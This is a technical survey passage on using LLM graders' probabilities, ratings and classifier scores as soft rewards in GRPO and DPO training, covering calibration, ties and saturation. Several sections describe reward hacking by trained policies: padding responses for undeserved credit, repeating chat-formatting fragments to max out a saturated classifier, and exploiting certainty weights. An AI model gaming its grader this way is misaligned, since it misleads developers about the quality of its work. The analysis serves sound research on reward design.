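### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) offers an early argument for soft verdicts. It trained an assistant to be harmless using a model's judgments in place of human ones. A feedback model read a conversation, two responses labeled A and B, and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues normalized the feedback model's probabilities for A and B and used them as target labels for a preference model, which supplied the reward in reinforcement learning.

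These soft labels led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1. The feedback model was pretrained but had no assistant training, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a separate set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between answers, the preferred answer was usually clear from its written reasoning, and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so they used that range. An assistant trained on unclamped probabilities gave more extreme responses.

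They describe these improvements as qualitative and give no scores for the separate settings. For the reasoning version, they also switched from the pretrained model to one trained for helpfulness with human feedback, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the extreme probabilities.

Clamping has a different effect on a rubric reward than on preference model training. A preference model trained on a label of 0.98 learns to separate the two responses by a score difference of about 3.9, while a label of 0.6 reduces that difference to about 0.4. But if a developer clamps saturated rubric verdicts in the same way, every pass becomes 0.6 and every fail becomes 0.4, and GRPO's normalization then produces exactly the same advantages as hard verdicts.

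### Repairs and the labels they need

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a probability by a constant $T$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes choosing the $T$ that makes a held-out set of labels most probable. A logistic fit, also called Platt scaling, adds an offset:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling is the case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The table applies both to three probabilities, using $T = 1.75$ and an invented offset of −0.8:

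| Original probability | Temperature scaling | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Temperature scaling pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle but leaves 0.5 unchanged, so correcting a grader that passes too many responses requires something else, such as the offset in a logistic fit. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a temperature of 1.75 to bring a trained classifier close to perfect calibration. That classifier was already reasonably calibrated, so the result is weak evidence about a saturated language model.

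Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability should never produce a lower repaired one. It can fit irregular errors, but it needs more labels. It also produces a step function, so all original probabilities on the same step get the same repaired value, which brings back some of the ties that soft verdicts had broken.

The number of labels needed for recalibration depends on how much the method has to estimate. With 100 labels in a bin, the standard error of the observed share of positive labels is up to 5 percentage points, so even a table with five bins needs about 500 labels for that precision. Fitting a single temperature takes fewer labels than fitting an isotonic curve, because all the labels are used to estimate one number.

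In a rubric, each criterion needs its own correction. In the two-criterion example, the overconfident criterion needs a temperature of about 4.6 to turn 0.98 into 0.70. Applying that temperature to both criteria would turn the calibrated 0.70 into 0.55 and leave the imbalance in place. But a criterion written for one prompt may never appear again, so in practice a developer would have to pool labels across similar criteria, such as those about tone or those about numerical facts, and hope that the grader makes similar errors within each group.

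**Other uses of labels.** *Autorubric* (2026) puts labeled examples in the grader's prompt, with a balanced mix of verdicts so that the grader doesn't infer a typical pass rate from them. This may make the grader less likely to pass everything, but real verdicts are rarely balanced, so the resulting probabilities still need checking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate a grader's true positive and true negative rates and correct its average pass rate. This is useful for reporting a model's accuracy, but a correction shared by all rollouts cancels out in GRPO.

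Matching overall frequencies can also make the order of the scores less accurate. Distribution calibration reweights ratings so that each rating becomes about as common as it is among human ratings. When Asato and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-14B's ratings of summary coherence, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.464 to 0.311.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates each criterion's reliability without human labels, using the agreement between several graders, and drops criteria with low agreement. This removes criteria that graders interpret differently, but it keeps any criterion on which they all make the same mistake.

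### Learning how people answer the whole rubric

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to predict human ratings from a grader's probabilities. The grader, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about qualities of a dialogue such as naturalness, conciseness and overall satisfaction, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The network receives the probability of every possible answer to all nine questions, so a low probability of good citations, for example, can lower its prediction for overall satisfaction.

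The network also learns how individual people use the scale. Its first layer is

$$z_1 = \sigma\left((W_1 + W_1^a)\,[1; x]\right)$$

where $x$ holds the grader's probabilities, $W_1$ contains weights shared by everyone, $W_1^a$ contains adjustments for human judge $a$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A second layer has the same form, and the output is a probability for each rating that judge $a$ might give. Training first covers all nine questions and then concentrates on overall satisfaction.

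The training data were 741 sets of ratings from 24 judges, covering 250 artificial dialogues about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The predictions of overall satisfaction had a root-mean-square error below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated grader. With only the grader's answer to the overall question as input, the network improved on the uncalibrated grader but still predicted poorly, so the other eight questions contributed much of the gain.

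This approach learns how much each criterion matters, and it can reverse the order of two responses when human ratings support it. It depends on asking the same nine questions about every dialogue, because the network's inputs would have no fixed meaning if each prompt had a different rubric.

### Using uncertainty as a weight

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, keep hard verdicts but give uncertain ones less weight. They ask the grader about each criterion with six paraphrased prompts at temperature 0 and take the majority verdict. They also run the grader on about 2,000 labeled criteria and record the distance $s_i$ between each label and the share of passes. A new verdict, whose distance from the share of passes is $s$, gets the weight

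$$w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

before normalization, where $N$ is the number of labeled criteria. Their theorem limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight. It doesn't guarantee that a verdict with a high weight is correct. A unanimous verdict has $s = 0$ and always gets a weight of 1, even when it is wrong.

In their tests, this weighting chose the preferred response more often than equal weights did. With DeepSeek V4 Pro grading answers to research questions, accuracy was 69.8% with this weighting, 63.3% with equal weights, and 64.5% with majority voting alone. After they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 150 steps, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, was 76.5% with their weights and 61.9% with equal weights. The equal-weight baseline used one prompt per criterion, so the gain in training includes the benefit of voting over six prompts.

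The formula has a weakness that a policy could exploit. Suppose 80% of the labeled verdicts were unanimous and correct, so that a 5–1 verdict gets a weight of about 0.2. A response passes three of four criteria unanimously and fails the last one:

| Vote on the failed criterion | Equal weights, hard verdict | Equal weights, share of passes | Certainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 against | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
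| 5–1 against | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

If a response fails a criterion but gets the grader to pass it under one prompt out of six, certainty weights nearly remove that criterion from the score. The response gains 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the reward uses the share of passes. This happens because the formula reduces the weight of uncertain fails as well as uncertain passes.

### Why calibration goes out of date

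Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of responses. Suppose a grader gives a probability of 0.9 that a response meets a criterion, whether the response is plain or padded, but 95% of plain responses meet it and only 40% of padded ones do. If 90% of the responses are plain, the share that meets the criterion is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, so the grader looks calibrated. If training makes half of the responses padded, that share drops to 0.675, but the grader still gives 0.9.

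Calibration also changes when responses really improve. At the error rates that Dash and colleagues measured, a pass from GPT-OSS-20B is right 76% of the time when responses meet half of the criteria and 97% of the time when they meet nine-tenths. This change affects all rollouts similarly, so it does little harm in GRPO. The padded responses are a greater danger because their undeserved credit gives them an advantage over plain responses to the same prompt.

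Several results suggest that a calibration correction fitted on one set of responses may not work on another. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a logistic curve to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that people agree with the grader's choice. Although it refits the curve for every grader and dataset, the expected calibration error still exceeds 0.07 in some cases. Bai and colleagues noted that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values, and reinforcement learning pushes responses toward those values.

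Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the policy's responses can weaken their guarantee, and they suggest recalibrating periodically. Recalibrating requires labels for new rollouts from the current policy, including those with the highest rewards. If the policy also acts as the grader, its probabilities can change even for old responses, so the previously labeled responses need regrading too.

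## Training on token probabilities, ratings and classifier scores

A grader can rank fixed responses well and still make a poor reward, so soft verdicts have to be tested by training policies with them. The cleanest experiment would train two policies with the same grader and prompt, changing only whether the reward uses the grader's probability or its verdict. Three studies published between August and October 2026 come close to this, but each also changes something else between its soft and hard runs. They use expected ratings, classifier scores, and ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion.

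### Expected ratings from two graders

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The grader received the whole rubric, without weights, and returned a single rating with no explanation. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt.

Their soft reward combines two graders. For grader $j$, they compute the expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$ from the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5. A grader with a wider spread gets less weight:

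$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1 + c_2}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

Suppose the first grader is certain of a 4 and the second splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3. The expected ratings are 4 and 2, the variances are 0 and 1, and the weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 3.33, compared with 3 for a plain average, and the reward is 0.67. Uncertainty reduces a grader's weight fairly mildly. An even split between neighboring ratings still gets a weight of 0.8, and the widest possible split, between 1 and 5, gets 0.2. With only one grader, the weight cancels and the reward is the expected rating divided by 5.

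They also filter out rollouts on which the graders disagree. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, they replace the rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero. For medicine, they chose a threshold of 0.30, or 1.2 points on the 5-point scale.

The table shows scores on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench. The untrained model scored 0.257.

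| Graders | Ratings | Filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | whole numbers | no | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | whole numbers | no | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | whole numbers | no | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | whole numbers | no | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | whole numbers | yes | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | expected | no | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | expected | yes | 0.364 |
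| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | whole numbers | yes | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek used only to filter | whole numbers | yes | 0.342 |

Without the filter, the soft reward from two graders did slightly worse than a whole-number rating from either grader alone. The filter added 0.034 to that soft reward and 0.040 to the whole-number ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek.

The table's closest comparison of whole-number and expected ratings is between two runs that used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with the filter. The run with whole-number ratings scored 0.295 and the one with expected ratings scored 0.364, but the latter also added the confidence weights, and the listed settings give a 10-point scale for whole-number ratings and a 5-point scale for expected ones. The 0.295 is also suspiciously low. Both graders did better alone, and GPT-4o-mini's whole-number ratings scored 0.342 when DeepSeek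 only helped with the filtering. For 0.295 to be typical, averaging in a second grader of about equal strength would have to lower the score by almost 0.05. A run with both graders, whole-number ratings and no filter would help to check this, but the study doesn't report one, or any run that uses a single grader's expected rating.

### How much two runs can differ

The HealthBench scores appear to come from one training run per setting. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

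That variation seems to be large. Liu and colleagues tried different filter thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek and evaluated the policies on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts. The score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of rollouts, and 0.330 when it dropped 5%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score while dropping 5% would raise it.

A test of the confidence weights supports the same conclusion. With the filter on, replacing $1/(1+V)$ with the probability of the most likely rating lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. Using only the more confident grader's rating gave 0.198. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight must reflect the spread of the whole distribution.

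This result would be surprising, because the first replacement barely changes the reward. When one grader splits evenly between two neighboring ratings and the other is certain, the uncertain grader's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The reward moves by less than 0.03, since the filter has already removed every rollout on which the two graders differ by more than 1.2 points. Either GRPO greatly amplified this small change, or two runs with nearly the same reward can produce very different results. It is unclear from the settings whether such amplification was possible, because they list standardization within each group but also `scale_rewards: false`, which turns off division by the standard deviation in that training library.

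The science results are more reliable because they average five training runs per setting. On GPQA-Diamond, training on expected ratings from both DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 0.372 without the filter and 0.412 with it. Training with GPT-4o-mini alone gave 0.400, and the best single grader gave 0.406. The filtered pair's lead over single graders is not statistically significant.

### Confident mistakes

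Liu and colleagues inspected logs from additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They had to switch from DeepSeek-V3.1 because it no longer returned token probabilities, which is a risk for any reward that depends on a provider's interface. Across four runs with 25,600 rollouts, the filter removed about 25%. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the removed rollouts, so the filter mostly corrected for that grader's leniency.

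One of those prompts concerns a girl who refuses to give her mother bone marrow. Under the rubric, it is essential to state clearly that nobody should override her refusal, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek's was 1.96.

An expected rating of 4.99 requires a probability of at least 0.99 on the 5. The soft rating therefore removes almost none of the undeserved credit, and the variance is so small that the confidence weight stays close to 1. The second grader exposed the mistake, but the filter can't catch a mistake that both graders make. It also gives the rollout zero advantage instead of a penalty, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the response that DeepSeek marked down.

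Training made responses much longer. The table gives average lengths for the 1,000-prompt evaluation, which cut responses off at a token limit equivalent to about 4,000 characters.

| Training grader | Average characters | Responses of 4,000 characters or more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
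| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

The table covers only single graders with whole-number ratings, so it can't show whether expected ratings encourage longer answers. One comparison hints that they don't prevent them. GPT-OSS-120B's policy scored 0.322 in the full evaluation, which allowed 8,192 tokens, and 0.208 under the shorter limit. The policy trained on expected ratings without the filter dropped similarly, from 0.330 to 0.263, which is no better than the untrained model under that limit. Long answers being cut off would explain both drops, though the two expected-rating scores may come from different runs.

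GPT-4o-mini graded responses both during training and in the final HealthBench evaluation, which could have favored the policies trained on its grades. Liu and colleagues regraded the saved HealthBench responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, and found that using GPT-4o-mini for both had mainly inflated the score of the single-grader baseline. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 33.9 to 30.8 on a 100-point scale, while the best combination fell from 36.4 to 35.5.

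### Classifier scores in place of written verdicts

Xie and colleagues graded one criterion at a time, which is closer to the weighted sum used in most rubric rewards than a single rating for the whole rubric. They compared three kinds of judgment from the same Qwen3 models: a written verdict, the probability of "Yes", and the output of a classifier trained on the models' hidden states to predict GPT-4o's labels.

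They first tested all three on fixed responses to 300 science questions, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. They scored each grader by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for passes and for fails, so a grader can't do well by passing everything.

| Grader | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
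| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The test in the middle column turned every probability into a pass or fail at one half, which is the same as taking the more probable of the two answers. The apparent advantage of probabilities over written verdicts therefore probably comes from the prompts. For a written verdict, the grader is told to put a 0 or 1 inside a box, and for a probability, it is told to answer with one word, "Yes" or "No".

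The classifier's advantage comes largely from learning GPT-4o's standard. The 1.7B model's written verdicts passed criteria that GPT-4o had failed in 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the classifier. The classifier more often failed criteria that GPT-4o had passed, in 9.0% of decisions compared with 4.2%. Xie and colleagues also doubled the test set by adding responses from two model families absent from the classifier's training data. On this larger set, which still included the original responses, the 1.7B classifier's macro-F1 dropped to 0.741, far above the written verdicts' 0.394. Accuracy on unfamiliar responses matters for a reward because training keeps changing the responses.

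On a second collection of more general prompts, each with a rubric rewritten into six criteria, most of the classifier's advantage disappeared with larger models. The 8B model's weighted accuracy was 0.888 for written verdicts, 0.907 for the probability of "Yes" and 0.914 for the classifier. A developer with a capable grader may therefore gain little from training a classifier.

Xie and colleagues then used the graders to provide rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, with four rollouts per prompt, and changed only the grader between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored the policies on 100 held-out prompts.

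| Reward | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B classifier | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B classifier | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B classifier | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B classifier | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Training with the 1.7B classifier produced the best policy. Cumulative grading time was 25.0 hours for the 8B written verdicts and 2.3 hours for the 1.7B classifier, a ratio of 10.7. Total training time fell by less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because grading calls run in parallel and the rest of the training takes just as long.

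The difference in quality is less certain than the difference in time. The intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap widely, and each reward had only one training run. GPT-4o supplied both the classifier's training labels and the final scores. The 8B model that wrote verdicts had no such labels to learn from, so the classifier had an advantage in predicting GPT-4o's final scores. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the 1.7B classifier's policy to the untrained model on 72 of 100 prompts and the untrained model on 6, which supports the claim that training helped. They did not compare the classifier's policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

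The two 8B rows are more informative about soft verdicts because the same model supplies both rewards. The policy trained on the hard written verdicts scored higher, 0.594 against 0.506, even though those verdicts agreed with GPT-4o much less often on fixed responses. This still isn't a direct test, because the classifier has its own trained weights, so its scores are not the probabilities behind the written verdicts.

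Xie and colleagues did not use the probability of "Yes" as a reward. Like the classifier, this probability takes one pass through the grader, but it needs no labels from GPT-4o. For the 8B model, it was also clearly more accurate than the written verdict in the fixed-response test. Training one model on this probability and another on the same probability rounded to 0 or 1 would have tested whether the unrounded values make a better reward.

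### Saturated rewards

On fixed responses, the classifiers got more accurate as the underlying model grew. As rewards, they got worse above 1.7B. Xie and colleagues suggest saturation as the cause. They looked at eight groups of rollouts for each of three graders, all saved at step 800:

| Reward | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 | GPT-4o's score for the policy |
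|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B classifier | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B classifier | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The 8B classifier gave every rollout in these groups nearly full marks, which Xie and colleagues say leaves GRPO little to rank. But if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, saturated rewards are worse than tied ones, because the policy trains on differences in the fourth decimal place as strongly as on large ones.

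The same numbers could also mean that the policy learned to raise the 8B classifier's scores without improving its answers. In one saved response, which GPT-4o scored 0, the policy repeated fragments of chat formatting. The last column of the table also suggests this explanation, since the 8B classifier's average reward was about 0.49 above GPT-4o's score for the policy, compared with 0.27 for the 1.7B classifier and 0.11 for the written verdicts. The rewards and GPT-4o's scores come from different prompts, so only the large gaps are informative.

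All of the measurements come from step 800, so they can't show whether the reward was saturated from the start or became saturated as the policy trained on it. Grading the untrained policy's rollouts with each classifier would distinguish the two. Saturation from the start is plausible, because the hidden state of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers and the classifier was trained on fewer than 3,766 labels. With more weights than labels, a linear classifier can usually fit its training data perfectly, and further training then pushes its outputs toward 0 and 1. The 1.7B model's hidden state is half as long.

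Saturation also has not been established as the reason for the 4B result, because there are no such measurements for the 4B classifier. Its score of 0.588 is within the range that chance could produce if it were as good as the 1.7B classifier.

### Ratings for each criterion

A developer without token probabilities or a classifier can ask the grader to rate each criterion on a scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion, dividing the ratings by 10 before adding them up. These ratings express partial credit, not probability, because the prompt defines 1 to 9 as partial satisfaction. The true/false prompt instead tells the grader to fail a criterion if any part of it is missing.

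The experiments used two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and two graders, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy was trained with each grader, separately on medical and science prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B then scored each trained policy on two tests from the field it was trained on, giving 16 comparisons. The ratings had the higher average in 10 of them.

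If both formats were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a format picked in advance would still win 10 or more of the 16 about 23% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because each policy was evaluated on two tests. The average gain from ratings was 0.007. The difference between the graders stands out. Ratings won 7 of 8 comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and 3 of 8 with the 3B model.

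The prompts differ in another way. The true/false prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, and the rating prompt lists the score first and the explanation second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this order separately with true/false verdicts, and putting the verdict first gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Their published scores make it possible to compare ratings with true/false verdicts in the same order:

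| Grader | Ratings against explanation-first verdicts | Ratings against verdict-first verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | won 3 of 8, average +0.004 | won 0 of 8, average −0.015 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | won 7 of 8, average +0.011 | won 7 of 8, average +0.011 |

With the order matched, ratings did better than verdicts in 7 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 9. The small grader did worse with ratings every time, and the stronger grader did better with them nearly every time. Plausibly, a grader must be able to tell a 4 from a 7 before the finer scale adds information. Ratings also did better on three of four tests in a smaller check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and grader, though those results are from each policy's best checkpoint.

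The better training results did not come from more accurate grading. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared each grader's grades on responses saved during training with those of three larger models. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, while the 3B model's ratings were more accurate in three of the four. However, accuracy was measured differently for the two formats. A true/false verdict had to match the majority of the three larger models, while a rating was compared with their average and got credit for coming close.

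The same applies to stability. When the graders judged each response five times, ratings agreed with each other more than verdicts did in seven of eight settings. A rating that moves from 6 to 8 counts as 80% agreement, while a verdict that flips counts as none. This is a fair way to count for a reward, because the change in rating moves the criterion's value by 0.2 and the flipped verdict moves it by 1. Ratings may therefore help by reducing grading noise, even when they are no more accurate than verdicts.

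### How much ties matter

Zhang, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that ratings break ties. Ratings lowered the share of tied pairs within groups in all eight settings, and the share of completely tied groups in seven. With hard verdicts, when the grader judged each criterion separately and wrote an explanation first, between 26% and 38% of the pairs in a group had equal rewards. But only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were completely tied, and only those produce no update. With eight rollouts and several weighted criteria, at least one rollout usually has a different reward.

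Soft verdicts therefore had few silent groups to rescue in these runs. Two other changes to the grading prompt produced far more ties, which gives a rough idea of what ties cost:

| Policy, grader and field | Grading | Tied pairs | Fully tied groups | Scores on the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 and 0.321 |
| | verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 and 0.323 |
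| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | one criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 and 0.516 |
| | whole rubric in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 and 0.494 |

In the medical example, dropping the explanation left almost 39% of groups without any signal, but the policy was just as good. The science policy got worse when the grader judged the whole rubric at once, but that change also made the small grader more lenient and generally less accurate, so the ties may not be the cause. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, and ties could matter more later in training, once most rollouts pass most criteria.

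Whether a tie is worth breaking also depends on its cause. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes criteria that every response fails because nothing in the prompt makes them achievable. One vague prompt asked how much testosterone is safe for men. A language model narrowed it to a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and a criterion then required the response to state the guideline's figure of 916 ng/dL. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria. A soft verdict would separate those responses, probably by giving more credit to the one that sounded most like a citation of the guideline, so GRPO could reinforce invented figures.

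To fix this, they changed the prompt and the rubric but kept the verdicts binary. When they rewrote the same question as a case that included the patient's test result, it got 13 criteria, 10 of which separated the responses. They also kept only prompts on which the starting policy passed 20% to 50% of the time. Without that selection, the final policy scored 69.7 instead of 76.5 on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard.

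### One grader and two rewards

The design closest to a direct test comes from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, where Su and colleagues define a hard and a soft reward from the same grader. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 or 0. The hard reward is that output. The soft reward uses the probability of the output token:

$$r = \begin{cases} P(1) & \text{if the grader outputs 1} \\ 1 - P(0) & \text{if the grader outputs 0} \end{cases}$$

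Any other output earns 0. If all the probability is on "1" and "0", both lines give the same number, so the soft reward doesn't depend on which of the two tokens the grader samples. If other tokens have some probability, a response oddly gets a slightly higher reward when the grader fails it than when the grader passes it. With 0.25 on "1", 0.70 on "0" and 0.05 elsewhere, the reward is 0.25 for a pass and 0.30 for a fail. Renormalizing over the two tokens would give 0.26 in both cases.

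The hard reward is a random draw, so comparing these two rewards mostly measures the benefit of removing noise. The grader also makes one decision about a final answer, so the comparison doesn't involve adding probabilities from criteria with different scales.

A direct test for rubrics would compare three rewards for each criterion: the grader's probability, that probability rounded to 0 or 1, and a 0 or 1 drawn at random with that probability. One grader call can supply all three. Running each with and without division by the standard deviation would show whether GRPO's normalization cancels the benefit. Each setting would need several training runs because the HealthBench scores seem to vary so much.

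Such a test would be affordable. A 100-step run by Liu and colleagues took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, and the part of the grading done by GPT-4o-mini cost $0.99. Grading seven or eight criteria separately might raise that to about $7. Running six settings five times each would then take around 30 hours on the same machine and cost around $220 in grading fees.

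## Training on repeated grades, and what they cost

Averaging repeated grades is the other main way to get soft verdicts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does this on a large scale in its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

### A checklist graded 25 times

RLCF starts from 130,000 user instructions. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, reads responses of varying quality, writes a checklist of the ways they could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes two new responses, and the developer turns them into training data as follows:

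1. The 72B model gives each response 25 scores from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, and the developer takes the mean.
2. If a short program can check the item exactly, such as by counting a letter, the developer averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the grader's mean.
3. The importance weights combine the item scores into a total for each response.
4. The developer keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and labels the response with the higher total as preferred.
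5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on these pairs by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other one.

For example, suppose the grader's mean on one item is 70 and the program returns 100, so the item scores 85. If that item has weight 100, and a second item with weight 50 scores 40, the total is (100 × 85 + 50 × 40) / 150 = 70.

RLCF improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The table also shows a baseline in which the same grader scored each response 25 times, using a nearly identical prompt without a checklist.

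| Benchmark | Before training | 25 scores, no checklist | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable format instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the gain, since the baseline left the policy slightly or clearly worse on every row. One of the published examples suggests why. The policy was asked to translate a greeting into Spanish and produced one correct translation and one string of garbled fragments in several languages. Without a checklist, the grader's average was 100 for both. Its 25 scores must have been practically identical, so there was no noise to average out. When a checklist item asked whether the translation was accurate and complete,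 the grader's scores were 95.2 for the correct translation and 0 for the garbled text.

The baseline also lacked the program checks, but those account for only part of the difference. On FollowBench, RLCF scored 73.8 without the programs, still 3.5 points above the baseline. It scored 73.6 with the programs and no grader. Adding 25 scores per item from a 72B model to the program checks raised the score by 1.7 points and took up nearly all of the computation.

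### From 3 samples to 25

The RLCF researchers also trained policies with fewer scores per item. Grading took this long on one machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Scores per item | Hours | Hours per score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 92 | 3.7 |

Training itself took about 3 hours, so even the fastest grading took ten times as long. The number of scores made little difference to how well the policies did on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, fewer than 25 scores gave less consistent gains, with significant losses on constraints about content and the situation described in the prompt. The researchers suggest that averaging matters most for difficult, ambiguous constraints, which is plausible because a grader's scores should vary most on those. They also report moderate variation between their trained models on IFEval, so some of the FollowBench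 differences could be due to chance.

Going from 3 scores to 25 multiplied the samples by 8.3 but the time by only 2.9, probably because the grader reads the instruction, response and checklist item once and then generates all the scores from that reading. RLCF requests the scores together through vLLM, a program for running language models that supports this sharing. Each extra score adds only a few output tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because with a fixed reading time and a constant time per score, each additional score would add the same amount of time. Instead, each one added 4 hours between 3 and 5 scores, 6.4 hours between 5 and 10, and 1.3 hours between 10 and 25. The software probably also used the GPUs more efficiently in some runs than in others.

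### Why GRPO may need more samples than DPO

RLCF grades a fixed set of responses once, before training. DPO then uses only the order of each pair, and the 40% filter removes many of the pairs whose order is hardest to determine. Suppose a checklist has one item and the grader's scores for a response have a standard deviation of 20 points. With three scores per response, averaging ranks the worse response higher 38% of the time if the true gap is 5 points, but only about 0.1% of the time if it is 50. Using 25 scores lowers the 38% to 19% and makes almost no difference to the error rate when the gap is 50 points.

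GRPO keeps pairs of responses with close scores, and its division by the standard deviation can magnify a gap of a few points. The policy also writes new responses after each update, so it can learn behavior that the grader mistakenly rewards and repeat it. RLCF found that five scores are often enough, but that could be too few for GRPO. RLCF tested only preference-based training and left methods like GRPO to future work.

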